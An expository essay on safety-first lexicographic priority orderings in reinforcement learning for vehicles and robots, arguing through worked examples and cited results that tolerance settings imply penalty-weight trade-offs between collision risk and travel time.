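# Do safety-first priority orderings only hide the trade-off in their tolerance settings?

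## Weights, rankings and tolerances: what the dispute is about

A safety-first priority ordering specifies what a machine should do when safety conflicts with performance. The designer ranks the machine's objectives by importance, with safety first. A lower objective counts only when choosing between options that are equal, or that the designer treats as equal, on every higher one. Researchers also call such an ordering lexicographic, because dictionaries order words the same way, with the second letter mattering only when the first letters match. The usual alternative is a penalty weight, written λ. The designer multiplies measured danger by λ and adds the result to the performance cost, so that the machine has a single total to minimise.

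Designers of vehicles, drones and robots can use either weights or rankings. Supporters of rankings hold that "safety first" is easier to state and inspect than a weight, and easier to hold a company to. Critics answer that a ranking is unusable unless someone also sets a tolerance, the largest difference in safety that can be ignored. In their view, this choice trades safety against speed just as choosing a weight does, but fewer people examine the tolerance.

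### Policies, and three ways to choose one

Most of the dispute takes place in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. At each moment the machine is in some state (its position, speed and other sensor readings), takes an action such as braking or swerving, and receives a numerical score. The standard model of this, the Markov decision process, consists of the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the scoring function. The program learns a policy, a rule for what the machine does in every state. The best policy is the one with the best expected total score, but when there are two scores, say danger and travel time, every policy has two expected totals, and the designer needs a further rule for choosing between the pairs.

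Take a delivery vehicle for which training has produced six policies. The figures are illustrative and describe no real fleet.

| Policy | Serious collisions per million trips | Minutes per trip | Minutes + 3 × collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 30 | 33.0 |
| B | 1.2 | 24 | 27.6 |
| C | 2.0 | 20 | 26.0 |
| F | 3.0 | 19 | 28.0 |
| D | 4.0 | 17 | 29.0 |
| E | 8.0 | 16 | 40.0 |

Each policy is faster and more dangerous than the one above it. All six are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on the other, so the designer cannot rule any out just by comparing the figures.

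With a penalty weight of 3 minutes per unit of risk, the last column gives the totals, and C has the lowest. At this weight, one extra serious collision per million trips is offset by saving three minutes on every trip, which comes to three million minutes, or 50,000 hours of driving, per collision. People may find that figure shockingly low or needlessly high, but they can calculate it if the manufacturer publishes λ.

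Strict priority is a priority ordering with no tolerance, so any difference in safety, however small, decides the choice. It ranks policy A above policy B because B would save six minutes on every trip but cause one additional serious collision in five million trips. The ranking would be the same if B saved twenty minutes.

A priority ordering with a tolerance sits between these. The designer finds the safest achievable figure, here 1.0, and adds a slack, written δ, which is how much worse than that figure a policy can be and still count as equally safe. The designer then chooses the fastest policy within that limit. A slack of 0.2 admits A and B and yields B. A slack of 1.0 also admits C and yields C, the same policy that the weight of 3 produced. A slack of 3.0 admits everything except E and yields D, which takes 17 minutes and has four times the collision rate of A. The manufacturer could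 describe all three of these vehicles as putting safety first, although each slack in effect sets how many minutes a given gain in safety is worth.

### Slack and threshold

A tolerance can be a slack or a threshold, and the two behave differently when conditions change. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) illustrates the difference with two requests a traveller might make about speed. "At most 20% slower than the fastest I could" is a slack, because it is relative to the best achievable result. "In 30 minutes" is a threshold, a fixed level beyond which further improvement no longer counts.

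For the delivery vehicle, a threshold d of 2.0 serious collisions per million trips makes A, B and C equal on safety, so the vehicle uses C, the fastest of the three. A slack of 1.0 gives the same result, but only because the safest policy has 1.0 collisions per million trips. Suppose better brakes made a seventh policy possible, with 0.5 collisions per million trips and 28 minutes per trip. The slack would then allow only policies with up to 1.5 collisions, which would rule out C, and the vehicle would use B. The threshold would still select C. A slack therefore turns some of the benefit of safer technology into safety, while a threshold lets the operator keep using all of it for speed.

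The slack and the threshold also give different results in bad conditions. On an icy night, the safest possible policy might have a figure of 5.0. A slack of 1.0 would then permit figures up to 6.0, while no policy could meet the threshold of 2.0. The definition Tercan and Prabhu use clips each score at the threshold before comparing policies, so policies that meet the threshold tie, but differences among those that fail it still count. Since every policy fails here, the vehicle would use the safest one available.

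The threshold version closely resembles the constrained Markov decision process, which engineers used long before the current interest in rankings. The task there is to get the best expected performance while keeping expected danger under a limit. Tercan and Prabhu observe that when a machine can meet all its thresholds at once, their order of importance becomes irrelevant, and the ranked problem can be solved as a constrained one. With a single safety objective, then, "safety first, up to the threshold" and "as fast as possible, within the limit" describe different vehicles only when no policy meets the limit.

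A designer can also apply the tolerance to each decision instead of the whole trip, as a per-step tolerance (η). Many working algorithms do this because a vehicle at a junction compares actions, not entire policies. However, small allowances on many decisions may add up to a large one over the trip.

### Why researchers wanted rankings

Researchers proposed rankings mostly to avoid having to choose weights. In *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) called the choice of a weighting function "too onerous to use in practice". Realistic problems have a great many Pareto-optimal solutions, they argued, which are hard to picture and compare, and often there is no clear reason to prefer one over another. A person can be confident that safety matters more than cost without knowing whether the weight λ should be 3 or 30.

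Differing units make weights even harder to choose. Tercan and Prabhu grant that weights can be the better choice when every objective is measured in comparable quantities, for instance when all have a monetary value. Usually they are not comparable, and the designer has to add up money, time and carbon emissions. Choosing the weights then takes considerable domain knowledge and preliminary work, whereas to set an order of importance the designer only has to decide which objective comes before which.

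Designers can also get the weights wrong by accident. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars to cross intersections without traffic signals. Their paper, *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, describes weighted sums as hard to tune and dependent on context, and cites earlier findings that a misjudged sum can put comfort or efficiency ahead of safety. According to Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, even extreme weights do not guarantee that the machine maintains the higher-priority objective, and practitioners who use them still have to search through many trained policies for a suitable one.

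These arguments concern the designer's convenience. The argument about accountability comes from engineers at the self-driving company nuTonomy. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) define a rule as a function that measures how badly a course of events violates some requirement, and a rulebook as a set of such rules arranged by priority. If avoiding collisions ranks above staying on one's own side of a double line, a car that meets an obstacle too late to stop will cross the line, provided the other lane is clear. The company's production code had about 15 rules, and the engineers estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups.

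Censi and colleagues argue that priorities concerning safety and liability should be set by national and global regulation after an informed public discussion, not by engineers. Manufacturers could then treat the remaining choices as implementation details. The strongest argument for rankings is that they suit this kind of public decision. A parliament can debate whether protecting a pedestrian comes before obeying a lane marking, but it is hard to imagine one debating a coefficient in a cost function.

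### How the number came back

Wray and colleagues complained about weights and loosened the strict ranking in the same paper. They wrote that a strict order can be too rigid because it rules out exchanges such as "a large cost reduction for taking a minimal risk", and they introduced slack to permit them. From the start, then, slack was openly intended to let some trade-offs back in.

Their own demonstration is milder than that sentence suggests. It concerns a car that can drive itself on main roads and highways but needs a human driver elsewhere. When the driver is tired, the route planner ranks the driver's fatigue above travel time, and Wray and colleagues say that the driver should then get the roads suited to self-driving, with no slack. When the driver is alert, travel time comes first, with ten seconds of slack in the expected time to the destination so that the planner can favour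 roads on which the car can drive itself. The slack in this example is on time, but the method also allows a designer to put it on safety.

Later researchers did so for a more practical reason. A learning system has only a noisy estimate of how safe an action is, and that estimate shifts during training. Under strict priority, a meaningless difference in the second decimal place can decide which action the system takes. Abouelazm and colleagues warn that a car might give up significant progress for a negligible gain in clearance and remain stationary. They therefore give each objective a tolerance and treat two actions as equal if their scores differ by less than that. Some defenders of strict priority try to do without a tolerance, and Qiu and colleagues set theirs to zero by default, but a strict order is hard to maintain when estimates are uncertain.

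Somebody still has to choose the tolerance, and the objections to this are almost identical to the objections to choosing weights. Qiu and colleagues object to weighted sums because they require domain knowledge and extensive tuning. They also say that two earlier ranked methods require the designer to set thresholds to fit the scale of the scores, which takes prior knowledge and repeated tuning. If that is right, a designer who uses a ranking with a tolerance still has to do the work that the ranking was supposed to save. There may be less of that work, since a limit on collisions is easier to think about than an exchange rate between collisions and minutes, but only where the tolerance is a limit on collisions.

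The bluntest version of the objection comes from Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on machines that follow norms. One design it reviews forecasts reward and rule violations separately, and discards any action whose forecast violations exceed a threshold. Alcaraz calls the choice of that threshold "somewhat arbitrary". The thesis also reports that other researchers defended a threshold of their own by saying that, in engineering practice, such values come from empirical studies and risk assessments. That is a reasonable answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but it gives little reason to prefer rankings to weights, because an engineer could derive a weight from the same studies.

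Alcaraz nevertheless adopts a tolerance, finding strict priority too inflexible for some uses. In the thesis's example, a machine has three actions: *a* has a violation score of 0 and a reward of 10, *b* has −1 and 20, and *c* has −0.2 and 15. Strict priority selects *a*. With a tolerance of 0.3, *c* is treated as equal to *a* in compliance and is selected for its higher reward.

The thesis then suggests setting the tolerance automatically, as a percentage of the gap between the best and worst violation scores among the available actions. At 10 per cent, the gap of 1 gives a tolerance of 0.1, and the machine goes back to choosing *a*. If a fourth action with a disastrous violation score of −10 becomes available, the gap grows to 10, the tolerance rises to 1, and the machine chooses *b*, the worst of the original three. Adding an option that nobody would take has made the machine less careful,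 even though its stated priorities have not changed.

Even methods that their designers present as strict contain such numbers. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes safety as a "non-negotiable priority" and trains the machine in two phases, first to minimise danger and then to maximise reward. Formally, a policy qualifies for the second phase if its expected level of safety violations is no more than a threshold κ, called the "safety budget". The second phase also penalises violations using a multiplier λ, which the program raises whenever the measured level exceeds the budget and lowers when it falls below. The ranking therefore still contains a penalty weight, but the program adjusts it and the designer chooses κ.

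The nuTonomy rulebooks are similar. In one test, the rule on passing a stationary vehicle measures only the shortfall below a minimum distance, so any extra room doesn't count. Censi and colleagues propose that the car could learn this minimum from data to suit local driving habits, with the safety rules still ranked above it. The rulebooks also let the developer merge two rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, and in a test of lane changes near an intersection, the coefficient in that sum altered the car's planned path. The regulator's debate about priorities would not have settled the minimum distance or the coefficient.

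### Three questions in one

The question of whether rankings only hide the trade-off combines three questions that can have different answers: whether the trade-off still exists, whether an outsider can see it, and whether someone can be held to it.

Whether the trade-off remains is a mathematical and empirical question. It remains if varying the tolerance produces the same exchanges between danger and travel time as varying the weight. If a tolerance can produce policies that no weight can, or responds differently from a weight when the roads or the technology change, the ranking makes a substantive difference.

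Whether an outsider can see the trade-off depends on what the manufacturer discloses and in what units. A regulator or a pedestrian can understand a slack of 1.0 serious collisions per million trips. The tolerances of 0.4 and 0.2 that Abouelazm and colleagues tried apply to a statistical distance between predicted scores, after rescaling, and nobody could work out a collision rate from them. Watching the vehicle would not help either. Over 100,000 trips, policy A would produce 0.1 serious collisions on average, C 0.2 and D 0.4, so the record would most likely show none under any of the three.

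Holding someone to a setting requires a standard that somebody can check and a party who answers for a breach, but it does not always require access to the system's internals. In *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, Collenette and Dennis (2022) encoded the British Highway Code for a simulated car, marking which actions are required and which are only recommended. They argue that legal or regulatory bodies could verify obedience without the manufacturer revealing its source code. Such a check can show that a car kept the rules, but not whether a number in one of the rules was too generous. Conversely, a company might publish its exact slack without being obliged to keep to it.

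## What the mathematics shows: a tolerance implies a price

Under certain conditions, the critics' claim is a theorem. For every tolerance on danger, there is a penalty weight that trades danger against travel time at the same rate. The argument first turns the ranking into a limit on danger, then turns that limit into a weight. But some of the conditions fail in real machines, and a ranking and a weight can then select different policies.

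### From a ranking to a limit

Luis Pineda, Kyle Wray and Shlomo Zilberstein worked out the first step in 2015. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022) restate it in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, which is about reaching a goal when the outcome of each move is uncertain. The planning program takes the objectives in order of priority. Like the delivery vehicle's designer, it minimises the second cost within a limit set by the slack on the first. It then adds a second slack to the lowest second cost it found, and applies both limits when minimising the third cost.

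For the delivery vehicle, a slack of 1.0 means finding the fastest policy with no more than 2.0 serious collisions per million trips. An engineer who set a limit of 2.0 without ranking the objectives would be solving the same constrained decision problem. Strict priority can also be written this way. Li and Sun (2017), in *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference*, express it as a sequence of constrained problems in which every higher objective must stay at its best achievable value, which amounts to a slack of zero.

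With more than two objectives, the slacks interact. Suppose the designer ranks passenger comfort third, after safety and travel time. More slack on safety permits a faster best trip, which tightens the limit on travel time because that limit is relative to the best trip. The program then has less room to improve comfort, so a designer who relaxes safety in the hope of a smoother ride could get a rougher one. Miura and colleagues point to this effect when they discuss a simulated racing car whose results fluctuated as they raised the slacks.

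### From a limit to a price

The second step uses a device called a Lagrange multiplier. Instead of ruling out policies that exceed the limit, the program adds λ minutes to a policy's total for each unit of risk above the limit and subtracts λ minutes for each unit below it. It then minimises

minutes + λ × (collisions − limit).

The limit is a constant, so any policy that minimises this expression also minimises minutes + λ × collisions, which is the ordinary penalty-weight method. The multiplier is the value of λ at which the best policy under the limit also has the lowest total. It is the tolerance's implied price, and it equals the travel time the vehicle would save, per unit of risk, if the limit were slightly looser.

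For the delivery vehicle's six policies, slacks and weights correspond as follows. A slack exactly at a boundary shared by two rows selects the policy in the lower row.

| Slack | Policy | Collisions per million trips | Minutes per trip | Weights that select the same policy | Implied price of a collision, in hours of trip time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | A | 1.0 | 30 | above 30 | above 500,000 |
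| 0.2 to 1.0 | B | 1.2 | 24 | 5 to 30 | 83,333 to 500,000 |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | C | 2.0 | 20 | 1.5 to 5 | 25,000 to 83,333 |
| 2.0 to 3.0 | F | 3.0 | 19 | none | none |
| 3.0 to 7.0 | D | 4.0 | 17 | 0.25 to 1.5 | 4,167 to 25,000 |
| 7.0 and above | E | 8.0 | 16 | below 0.25 | below 4,167 |

A slack of 1.0 selects C, which also has the lowest weighted total when each unit of risk, one collision per million trips, is weighted at between 1.5 and 5 minutes. Above 5, B does better because it has 0.8 fewer units of risk than C and takes 4 minutes longer, which is 5 minutes per unit. Below 1.5, D does better because it saves 3 minutes for 2 extra units. Over a million trips, these weights equate one collision with 25,000 to 83,333 hours of trip time. A company that sets a slack of 1.0 acts as if it valued a collision within that range, whether or not anyone there has calculated it.

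The range is this wide because the list of policies is short. Suppose instead that the vehicle could be tuned continuously, and that accepting x units of risk above the minimum cut the trip from 30 minutes to 30 − 10√x minutes. Each slack would then imply a single price, 5/√x minutes per unit of risk. A slack of 0.25 implies a price of 10, a slack of 0.01 a price of 50, and a slack of 0.0001 a price of 500. The slack alone isn't enough to calculate the price, which also depends on how quickly extra risk shortens the trip.

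### The theorem and its conditions

Anyone can check the correspondence by hand for six policies, but a learning machine chooses among infinitely many. In many optimisation problems of that size, some limits have no matching weight. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that reinforcement learning is an exception under three conditions. The scores must be bounded. The machine must be free to randomise, for instance by braking with probability 0.7 and swerving with probability 0.3 in the same state. At least one policy must meet every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition).

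The "duality gap" in the title is the difference between the best performance achievable under the limits and the closest estimate of it that the weights can give. For any λ, the lowest total under the charge is an optimistic estimate of the travel time achievable within the limit, because the charge subtracts time from the totals of policies that meet the limit and does not exclude policies that break it. If even the least optimistic estimate across all values of λ is lower than the true figure, there is a gap, and no weight fully reproduces the limit. By the theorem, the gap is zero under the three conditions.

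The proof uses the share of time that each policy leads the machine to spend in each state, taking each action, with later moments counting for less. Expected danger and expected travel time are both weighted sums of these shares. For any two policies, there is a third whose shares are exactly the average of theirs, so its expected danger and travel time are also averages. The curve of best achievable performance against the limit therefore has no dents, because an averaged policy could always fill one. This means that at every point on the curve, a straight line can touch it without crossing it, and the slope of that line is the weight.

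Paternain and colleagues conclude that weights and limits produce the same set of Pareto-optimal outcomes, which supports the critics. But the same passage says that the relation between a weight and the corresponding limit is not simple, and that a limit is often considerably easier to specify. A designer who uses limits may therefore find the outcome she wants with less trial and error than one who uses weights.

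The result holds approximately for neural networks, which cannot represent every possible policy. A more expressive network can approximate an arbitrary policy more closely, which makes the remaining gap smaller. However, the theorem compares the best possible policies, and a training run may stop at a worse one.

Slater's condition holds for a ranking with any positive slack, however small, because the safest policy then meets the limit with room to spare. It fails when the slack is zero, because no policy is safer than the safest. The theorem therefore covers rankings with a tolerance but not strict priority. In the continuous example, the price grows without limit as the slack shrinks, and no finite weight makes the vehicle choose the safest policy. On the list of six, any weight above 30 does, but only because the list has nothing between A and B.

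### A ranking trained as a weighted sum

The link between rankings and weights also appears inside the training programs. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents methods for training a machine on ranked objectives, including policy-gradient methods. These repeatedly make small changes to the numbers that define the policy, each time in the direction that improves an estimated score. The designer supplies a ranking but no weights.

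When safety is ranked above performance, the program improves safety first. On a slower schedule, it improves performance, provided safety stays within a small tolerance of the level it has reached. The program enforces this condition with a multiplier λ, which it raises and lowers during training, as *LexiSafe* does. Skalse and colleagues collect the terms and show that each update follows a single weighted sum of the objectives. With two objectives, safety has weight β₁ + λβ₂ and performance has weight β₂, where β₁ and β₂ are the step sizes for the two schedules.

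The weight on safety relative to performance is the ratio of their coefficients, β₁/β₂ + λ. The method requires β₂ to shrink faster than β₁, so this ratio grows without limit as training goes on. The program approaches strict priority through this rising penalty weight. Performance can still improve because small changes to the policy hardly affect safety once it has settled near its best level. Any actual training run stops after finitely many steps, so its final weight is finite.

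The method also needs a tolerance, for the reason the theorem suggests. Without one, no policy would strictly satisfy the safety condition, and the argument for using a multiplier would fail. Skalse and colleagues therefore start with a positive tolerance and shrink it during training.

The ranking is still useful. A suitable weight λ depends on how the world responds to the machine's actions, which the designer doesn't know in advance. The program finds λ by trial, so the designer doesn't have to, but every step of training trades danger against performance.

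### Policies that no weight selects

In the table above, a slack of 2.0 selects F, with 3.0 collisions and 19 minutes. No weight selects F, because the weight would have to be both below 1 and above 2. It would have to be below 1 for F to beat C, because F saves one minute for one extra unit of risk, and above 2 for F to beat D, because D saves another two minutes for the next unit.

The theorem's second condition fails here because the table allows only the six policies, with no mixing between them. Under a limit of 3.0 collisions, the best policy, F, takes 19 minutes, while the highest lower bound from any weight is 18.5 minutes, at λ = 1.5, so the duality gap is half a minute. If the company assigns each vehicle C or D by coin toss, the fleet averages 3.0 collisions and 18.5 minutes, which beats F and closes the gap.

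Miura and colleagues give an even smaller example. Two paths lead to the goal. One has a first cost of 0 and a second cost of 1, and the other has a first cost of 1 and a second cost of 0. With a slack of 0.3 on the first cost, a planner that may not randomise must always take the first path, so its second cost is 1. A planner that may randomise takes the other path 30% of the time, which lowers its average second cost to 0.7.

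So the ranking can select a policy that no set of weights would select, but only one that randomisation would improve on. Whether this counts in favour of rankings depends on whether a manufacturer should randomise. A coin toss between C and D gives half the trips twice the collision rate of the other half, and after a crash the company would have to explain that chance had put the victim in the riskier half. Miura and colleagues accept that a policy without randomness can be useful when people need to interpret it. They also report that finding the best such policy for a ranking with slack is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. A company that rules out randomisation may therefore have to settle for an approximation, whichever method it uses.

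Even with randomisation, a weight may not single out the right policy. At λ = 1.5, policies C and D and every mixture of them have the same total, 23, so only the limit of 3.0 determines which mixture to use. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no weight singles out the right policy. A machine patrols two regions and must spend at least a third of its time in each. Subject to that, it should spend as much time as possible in a third place between them, where it cannot stay for two time steps in a row. The best policy is to choose with equal probability between the two moves available at each place, so that the machine spends a third of its time in each.

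No fixed weights lead a program to that policy. Suppose a moment at the middle place scores 1 point, and the designer chooses the scores for moments in the two regions. If both regions score less than 1, the machine does best by returning to the middle every other moment, which leaves too little time for at least one of the regions. If a region scores more than 1, the machine does best by staying permanently in the higher-scoring region. If both score exactly 1, every policy earns the same total, so the theorem still holds, but maximizing the total does not single out the right policy.

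Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the problem by letting the weights change while the machine is operating. When the machine has neglected a region, the weight on that region rises until the machine goes back. Over a long run the machine meets its limits and performs nearly as well as possible, but the weights frozen at any one moment can't be relied on to give a good policy. Supporters of tolerances can use this to argue that limits are better to inspect than weights. A regulator who demanded the machine's weights would get numbers that were correct only for that moment, whereas the limits would stay the same throughout.

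In 2015, Wray and colleagues offered a proof that rankings can produce behaviour that weights cannot. Their example has four states, in each of which the machine can stay or leave, and two objectives whose weights add up to 1. In the first state the machine stays only if the first objective's weight is above 1/3, and in the second only if it is below 1/3. The other two states have the same opposing conditions at 2/3. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, a special rule for ties could make the machine stay in both states of one pair, but no weights make it stay in all four states, as a ranking does.

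This result, their Proposition 6, is correct but proves less about "safety first" than it may seem to. All the slacks in the example are zero, so the result isn't about tolerances. The proof relies on the priority order changing between states, with the first objective ranked first in two of them and the second in the others, while the weights must be the same in every state. A designer who could also change the weights from state to state would probably get the same behaviour by giving nearly all the weight to whichever objective was ranked first. A vehicle that puts safety first on every road has a single order, so the proof does not apply to it.

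### One tolerance, several prices

A more practical difference appears when the same setting is used on many routes. Suppose the company uses its delivery vehicle on three routes and applies either a weight of 3 or a slack of 1.0 to each. The first route is the one with policies A to F. On all three, the safest policy has a rate of 1.0, so a threshold of 2.0 would give the same results as the slack.

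| Route | Options (collisions per million trips, minutes) | Weight of 3 selects | Slack of 1.0 selects | Price implied by the slack, in hours per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A to F | (2.0, 20) | (2.0, 20) | 25,000 to 83,333 |
| Second | (1.0, 30), (2.0, 29.5) | (1.0, 30) | (2.0, 29.5) | below 8,333 |
| Third | (1.0, 60), (2.0, 40), (4.0, 20) | (4.0, 20) | (2.0, 40) | 166,667 to 333,333 |

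On the second route, the slack doubles the collision rate to save half a minute. The weight, at 3 minutes per unit of risk, would allow this only if it saved at least three minutes. On the third route, where reducing risk takes a lot of time, the weight lets the collision rate rise to 4.0, while the slack holds it at 2.0. A weight fixes the exchange rate between time and risk but lets the risk vary from road to road, while a threshold caps the risk but lets the exchange rate vary. A slack fixes only the allowed distance from the safest option, so both can vary.

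Unequal prices waste both time and safety. With a million trips on each of the first two routes, the slack leads to 4 collisions and 49.5 million minutes of driving. If the company instead used the safe option for every trip on the second route, and on the first used C for three-quarters of the trips and D for the rest, there would be 3.5 collisions and 49.25 million minutes of driving. Both totals fall because a unit of risk saves 1.5 minutes on the first route and only half a minute on the second. But the collision rate on the first route rises from 2.0 to 2.5, and the people who live there may not accept greater safety on another road as compensation.

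The company could get this efficiency and keep a limit by applying the limit to the average over the whole fleet. The program would then use the allowed risk wherever it saved the most time. With a fleet average of 2.0 and trips divided equally between the first two routes, the second would run at 1.0 and the first, by mixing C and D, at 3.0. Now suppose the company wins new customers on the second route, so that it accounts for three-quarters of the trips. Because trips there run below the fleet limit, adding more of them leaves room for more risk on the first route. The vehicles on the first route can then use D every time, and their collision rate rises to 4.0, although nothing on that road has changed.

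Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) describe the general fact behind this in *Beyond Scalar Rewards: An Axiomatic Framework for Lexicographic MDPs*. In a constrained problem, the best policy can depend on how often the machine starts from each situation. With a single weighted score, one policy is best from every starting point. They prove that the same is true of strict priority, under an assumption about how the scores discount the future. The dependence therefore comes from the tolerance. However many customers live on the second route, the best choice on the first is C with a weight of 3 and A with strict priority. But under a fleet-wide slack or threshold, the danger allowed on one road depends on the traffic on another.

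### What follows when the cost of safety is uncertain

Economists have argued for decades about whether a regulator should set a price or a quantity. Martin Weitzman's article *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) gives the standard analysis. A regulator must fix either the price of a good or the amount of it before finding out what the good costs to produce. If the regulator fixes the price, the amount varies with the cost. If the regulator fixes the amount, producers supply it whatever it costs. Weitzman assumed that costs and benefits curve smoothly near the best amount, and derived the expected advantage of the price:

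σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2 × C″²).

σ² measures the uncertainty about costs. C″ is how fast the cost of one more unit rises as the amount grows. B″ is how fast the benefit of one more unit changes, and it is negative when each further unit is worth less than the last. Setting a price works better than setting a quantity when the cost of one more unit rises faster than its benefit falls, and worse when it rises more slowly.

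The designer of a vehicle is in a similar position. Safety is the good, the harm avoided is the benefit, and the minutes lost are the cost. The designer sets the weight or threshold before anyone knows how many minutes will be lost to safety on each road, which the program determines later. The fourth collision in a million trips does about as much harm as the second, so the benefit of avoiding one more hardly changes and B″ is close to zero. The formula is then positive whenever costs are uncertain, which favours the weight over the threshold.

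The answer changes if harm rises abruptly at some level. A city might withdraw the company's licence once its rate passes 2.0, or people might have a right not to be exposed to more than a certain risk. On the third route, a weight of 3 would take the vehicle to 4.0 even if such a limit were lower. A threshold can be set at the limit, so it suits a regulator who believes one exists. Someone who cares mainly about how risk is distributed could also prefer a threshold for each road and accept the lost time, since Weitzman's formula counts only total benefits and costs.

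This analysis gives little support for using a slack, because a slack is neither a price nor a quantity. It responds to the lowest achievable risk, which is almost no guide to how much time the next unit of safety takes. All three routes have the same lowest risk of 1.0, yet moving from 2.0 to 1.0 takes half a minute on the second route and twenty minutes on the third. The case for a slack has to rest on its other properties, mainly that a designer can set one without knowing what level of safety is achievable.

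### When no policy meets the limit

That property matters most when no policy can meet the threshold, as on the icy night. Suppose a mountain road offers two policies, one with 3.0 collisions per million trips and a travel time of 25 minutes, the other with 4.0 collisions and 23 minutes. Neither meets a hard limit of 2.0, but a slack of 1.0 above the lowest achievable rate allows both and so selects the faster, more dangerous one.

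Miura and colleagues count it as an advantage that rankings with slack still have a solution where a constraint that is too tight has none. Skalse and colleagues likewise recommend rankings to designers who want a policy that is as safe as possible but do not know how safe that is. For a machine that can kill people, though, the lack of a solution can be useful, because the operator can learn from it that the vehicle does not belong on that road. The slack removes that warning and permits twice the risk that the threshold would have allowed. A training program with an adjustable multiplier, λ, would keep raising it while the measured risk stayed above 2.0. This would push the vehicle towards the safer of the two policies, and engineers could at least treat a multiplier that never settles as an alarm.

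Safety-first rankings can also violate the condition that guarantees a solution. Miura and colleagues prove that some policy is both best under the ranking and certain to reach the goal, provided that every policy that might never reach it has an infinite cost on the top objective. This condition holds when the top objective is travel time, as in their racing example, which ranks the number of time steps first and unsafe locations third, but it fails when the top objective is collision risk and a vehicle that stays parked has none.

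The effect of a slack also depends on whether the vehicle may stay parked. The figure of 1.0 for the safest policy on the delivery route assumes that the vehicle makes the trip. If staying in the depot is also an allowed policy, with zero collisions, then a slack of 1.0 sets the limit at 1.0 instead of 2.0, and the vehicle must use A and take 30 minutes instead of 20. With strict priority, it would never leave. Whether the designer lets the vehicle refuse a trip can therefore matter as much as the slack, and readers could not learn this from a published slack alone.

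### Constraint, penalty and strict ranking compared

In an appendix, Shakerinava and colleagues set the constrained method, the penalty method and strict ranking side by side.

In their example, a machine must reach a target on the far side of an unsafe region. The cost is the length of the path, and the risk is the share of the path that lies inside the region. Strict ranking sends the machine all the way around the region, while the penalty method gives a shorter path through it. The constrained method can give either path, depending on the threshold, and a threshold of zero gives the same detour as strict ranking.

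The comparison shows clearly that only strict ranking, of the three, needs no number. It is weaker evidence against penalties, because it shows the penalty path for a single weight. A larger weight might also send the machine round, just as any weight above 30 results in policy A for the delivery vehicle. Shakerinava and colleagues allow that a simpler single score may be enough if the environment is known and fixed, but in their view the designer cannot choose one weight in advance that will reproduce strict priority in every environment.

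The appendix leaves out ranking with a slack, which most working systems use. On the same map, a small slack would let the machine cut across a corner of the unsafe region whenever that shortened the path, and its path would then look like the penalty path. Shakerinava and colleagues also say that lexicographic objectives are appropriate only where they cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

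## Arguments about strict priority: can the tolerance be zero?

The implied trade-offs calculated so far all come from tolerances larger than zero. A supporter of rankings can accept the mathematics and reply that a true ranking sets the tolerance to zero. If any difference in danger decides the choice, no saving of time can make up for added danger, so there is no trade-off to hide. This position is logically consistent but hard for a machine to apply, because almost everything a vehicle does carries some danger, which nobody can measure exactly.

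### Preferences without an exchange rate

The standard theory of rational choice under risk is expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived from axioms in the 1940s. It deals with lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. On this theory, a rational person can compare any two lotteries (completeness) and does not rank them in a circle (transitivity). Mixing the same third lottery into both in the same proportion does not change which of the two she prefers (independence). Finally, for any good, middling and bad outcome, there is some probability at which she finds a gamble between the good and the bad exactly as attractive as the middling one for certain (continuity). Anyone who satisfies all four axioms acts as if maximising the average of a single number, called utility.

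The continuity axiom guarantees an exchange rate between delivery time and collision risk. Consider three outcomes, which are a 20-minute delivery, a 30-minute delivery and a serious collision. Continuity implies that the designer is indifferent, at some chance of a collision, between a certain 30-minute delivery and a gamble that results in either a 20-minute delivery or a collision. With a penalty weight of 3 minutes per unit of risk, that chance is about 3.3 in a million. A designer who refuses the gamble at every chance above zero violates continuity but can still satisfy all the other axioms.

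Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 what form such a designer's preferences must take. As Shakerinava and colleagues restate his theorem, anyone who satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence acts as if each outcome had an ordered list of utilities. Such a person prefers the lottery with the higher average on the first entry where the two lotteries' averages differ. If continuity also holds, one entry is enough. So preferences that satisfy the other three axioms but can't be represented by a single utility form a strict priority ordering.

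Hausner's theorem leaves the length of the list open. Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom, Safety First, that fixes it at two. They assume an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it. In symbols, for any safe lotteries p and q, the disaster o†, and every ε above zero,

εo† + (1 − ε)p ≺ q,

where ≺ means "is worse than". If a collision is the disaster, a one-minute trip with a one-in-a-billion chance of a collision is worse than a perfectly safe trip that takes all day. Continuity fails here because the gamble is worse than the slow trip at every chance above zero and better at zero, so at no point are the two equally good. Among safe outcomes, continuity still holds.

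In their Theorem 5, a safe outcome has the utility pair (0, u′), where u′ is its ordinary utility, and the disaster has the pair (−1, 0). A policy's average first entry is therefore minus its probability of disaster. The policy with the lower probability ranks higher, and u′ matters only when the probabilities are exactly equal.

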